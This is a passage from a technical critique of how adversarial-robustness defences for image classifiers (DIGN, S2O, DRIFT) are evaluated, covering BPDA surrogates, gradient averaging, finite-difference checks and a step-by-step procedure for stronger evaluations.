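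Those estimates are probably still too high. They use five draws per step, and with 20 draws ViT-B/16 kept only 38.57%. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, as the description suggests, five draws include all four filters in only 23% of steps, while 20 draws do so about 99% of the time. Computing the gradient once for each filter and averaging the four would give the attacker the exact average without sampling. The designers don't report this attack.

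The quality of that average matters because the defence depends on disagreement between the filters. Without the two training terms that separate their gradients, ResNet-v2 kept 3.70% accuracy under the adaptive attack, compared with 53.78% for the full method. Against attackers who didn't know about the filters, both versions kept about 76%.

The evaluation also includes Square, a gradient-free attack that changes random square patches, but only in tests where the attacker was unaware of the defence. Running Square on the complete system would test robustness without relying on any gradient.

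### DIGN: nearly unrelated gradients

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) freezes an adversarially trained network and inserts small trainable units before its activation functions. It trains these units on images with random noise. To classify an image, the finished system adds fresh noise, then smooths the result with 50 passes of a bilateral filter, which blurs small differences but keeps strong edges.

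On CIFAR-10, the original network had 46.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows results for the defended one.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.31% |
| PGD, exact gradients, 20 steps | 79.57% |
| PGD with a different loss, exact gradients, 100 steps | 78.26% |
| AutoAttack, version for random defences | 76.11% |
| BPDA, 20 steps | 75.81% |
| Square, 5,000 queries | 75.69% |

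The first three attacks averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. The BPDA attack left out the noise, kept the filter on the forward pass and replaced it with the identity on the backward pass.

Ye and colleagues take the similar results of BPDA, Square and AutoAttack as support for the defence. The agreement makes a single faulty gradient a less likely explanation. But the results also show a mild case of the second warning sign, because BPDA and Square both did more damage than PGD with exact gradients, and BPDA did so with one gradient per step instead of 20.

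One possible reason is that 50 filter passes obscure the exact gradient, much as 50 rounds of JPEG did. Differentiating through only a few passes would test this. Another is that 20 draws are too few. Ye and colleagues compared gradients from different noise draws without the filter and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.00095. If the gradients have similar lengths, the ratio of random variation to shared signal in an average of K draws, measured by squared length, is about

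(1 − 0.00095) / (0.00095 · K) ≈ 1,050 / K

With 20 draws, the noise is about 52 times as large as the signal. An attacker would need about 1,050 draws to make them equal. Repeated steps also average out some of the noise, so an attack may succeed with fewer draws per step, but the longest attack in the table took only 100 steps.

Ye and colleagues varied the number of draws. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 74.90% with five draws to 68.67% with 30 and was still dropping. With the filter, it fell only from 80.49% to 79.67%. They interpret the smaller drop as greater stability, but the filter could also produce this pattern by making the gradient less useful.

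An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is also worth rechecking, because it barely lowered the defended network's accuracy, from 82.31% on clean images to 82.22%. The same attack lowered the original network's accuracy from 82.19% to 58.18%.

The evaluation runs BPDA for at most 20 steps and omits larger perturbation budgets, which would show whether accuracy eventually falls to zero. The true robust accuracy is therefore uncertain, but a stronger attack wouldn't necessarily break the defence.

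### S2O: BPDA with nothing to replace

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to adversarial training that reduces correlations between a network's weights. The finished classifier is an ordinary ResNet-18 with no preprocessor, randomness or non-differentiable step. The paper still tests it with 20 iterations of BPDA and presents the result as further evidence of robustness.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
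|---|---|---|
| None | 83.65% | 58.45% |
| BPDA, 20 steps | 78.87% | 54.01% |
| PGD transferred from another network | 63.87% | 38.60% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.11% | 30.58% |

BPDA without a replaced step is PGD, so the first and last attacks in the table should have given almost the same accuracy, but they differ by more than 20 points on both datasets. Jin and colleagues don't say which step they replaced or which surrogate they used, so the cause is unclear. The exact gradient worked far better than BPDA here, and even adversarial examples from another network lowered accuracy more than BPDA did.

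The BPDA test therefore adds no evidence for S2O. The evidence comes from the other attacks, which show a small gain. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.3% with the extra term and 47.1% without it.

### Checking a gradient with finite differences

An evaluator can check a surrogate by moving the image slightly and measuring what happens to the loss. For a direction d and a step size h, the gradient g predicts a slope of d·g, and the real model gives

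[ L(x + h·d) − L(x − h·d) ] / (2h)

The designers of *DRIFT* ran this check on ViT-B/16 in ten random directions, with the identity as surrogate. The median difference between the two slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step size, which they considered small. But the slopes themselves are also tiny in random directions. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, and an image of the usual size for this network has 150,528 values, so a typical slope is

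1.67 / √150,528 ≈ 0.004

So the error was at least as large as the quantity being checked. Checking along the direction the attack will move is more useful, because the predicted slope there can be hundreds of times larger.

The step size matters as much as the direction. For k-Winners-Take-All, a very small step stays between two jumps, so the measured slope would match the exact gradient. For rounding, the measured slope would be zero. Neither result would help an attacker, who needs to know how the loss changes over a distance close to the budget. The largest step in the *DRIFT* check moved each value by about 0.00003 on average, roughly 1/600 of the attack's budget.

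Larger steps can be unreliable too. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, propose a defence that runs an attack on a second network and gives the resulting image to the classifier. When they measured one of the preprocessor's slopes, it vanished for steps below 0.00001 and fluctuated sharply for larger ones, because the inner attack ended at different images. BPDA also failed once the inner attack had more than four steps, which they attribute to surrogate errors accumulating over the steps. A single pair of measurements is therefore weak evidence about such a defence. Averaging over many random perturbations, as in the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, gives a better picture of the overall trend but takes much more computation.

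### A procedure for evaluators

These cases suggest the following procedure for a defence that seems to withstand BPDA.

1. Vary the surrogate, keeping the real defence on the forward pass. Try the identity, exact derivatives wherever they exist, and a shortened copy of any repeated step. A trained surrogate is worth adding, but it can imitate the output well and still have poor derivatives, as BaRT showed. If two surrogates leave very different accuracies, discard the higher one.
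2. Compare each gradient with finite differences along the attack's own direction. Use steps ranging from a single attack step to the whole budget, and keep the defence's random numbers fixed within each pair of measurements.
3. Increase the number of steps, restarts and random draws until accuracy stops falling. Then raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The second test is necessary because an attack with a wrong gradient can also level off.
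4. Run a gradient-free attack on the complete defended model, and try examples transferred from similar networks. If the defence is random, average its scores over several draws for each query. ME-Net's designers used two gradient-free attacks that cope badly with randomness, so their failure meant little.
5. Report the worst case for each image. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives every attack.

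The last step can change the result considerably. Ma and colleagues have a column headed "Worst", but it gives the lowest accuracy under any single attack. In the CIFAR-10 test of REAL, that was the 58.29% under the one-step attack. PGD left 62.43%, and clean accuracy was 78.82%. If the two attacks fooled completely different images, the accuracy over both would be

78.82 − (78.82 − 58.29) − (78.82 − 62.43) = 41.90%

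If they fooled mostly the same images, it would be close to 58.29%. Readers can't tell which from the two separate figures.

A random defence can misclassify an image by chance, and trying many attacks makes this more likely. The evaluator should therefore use one set of random draws to choose the most damaging image and a fresh set to measure accuracy on it.
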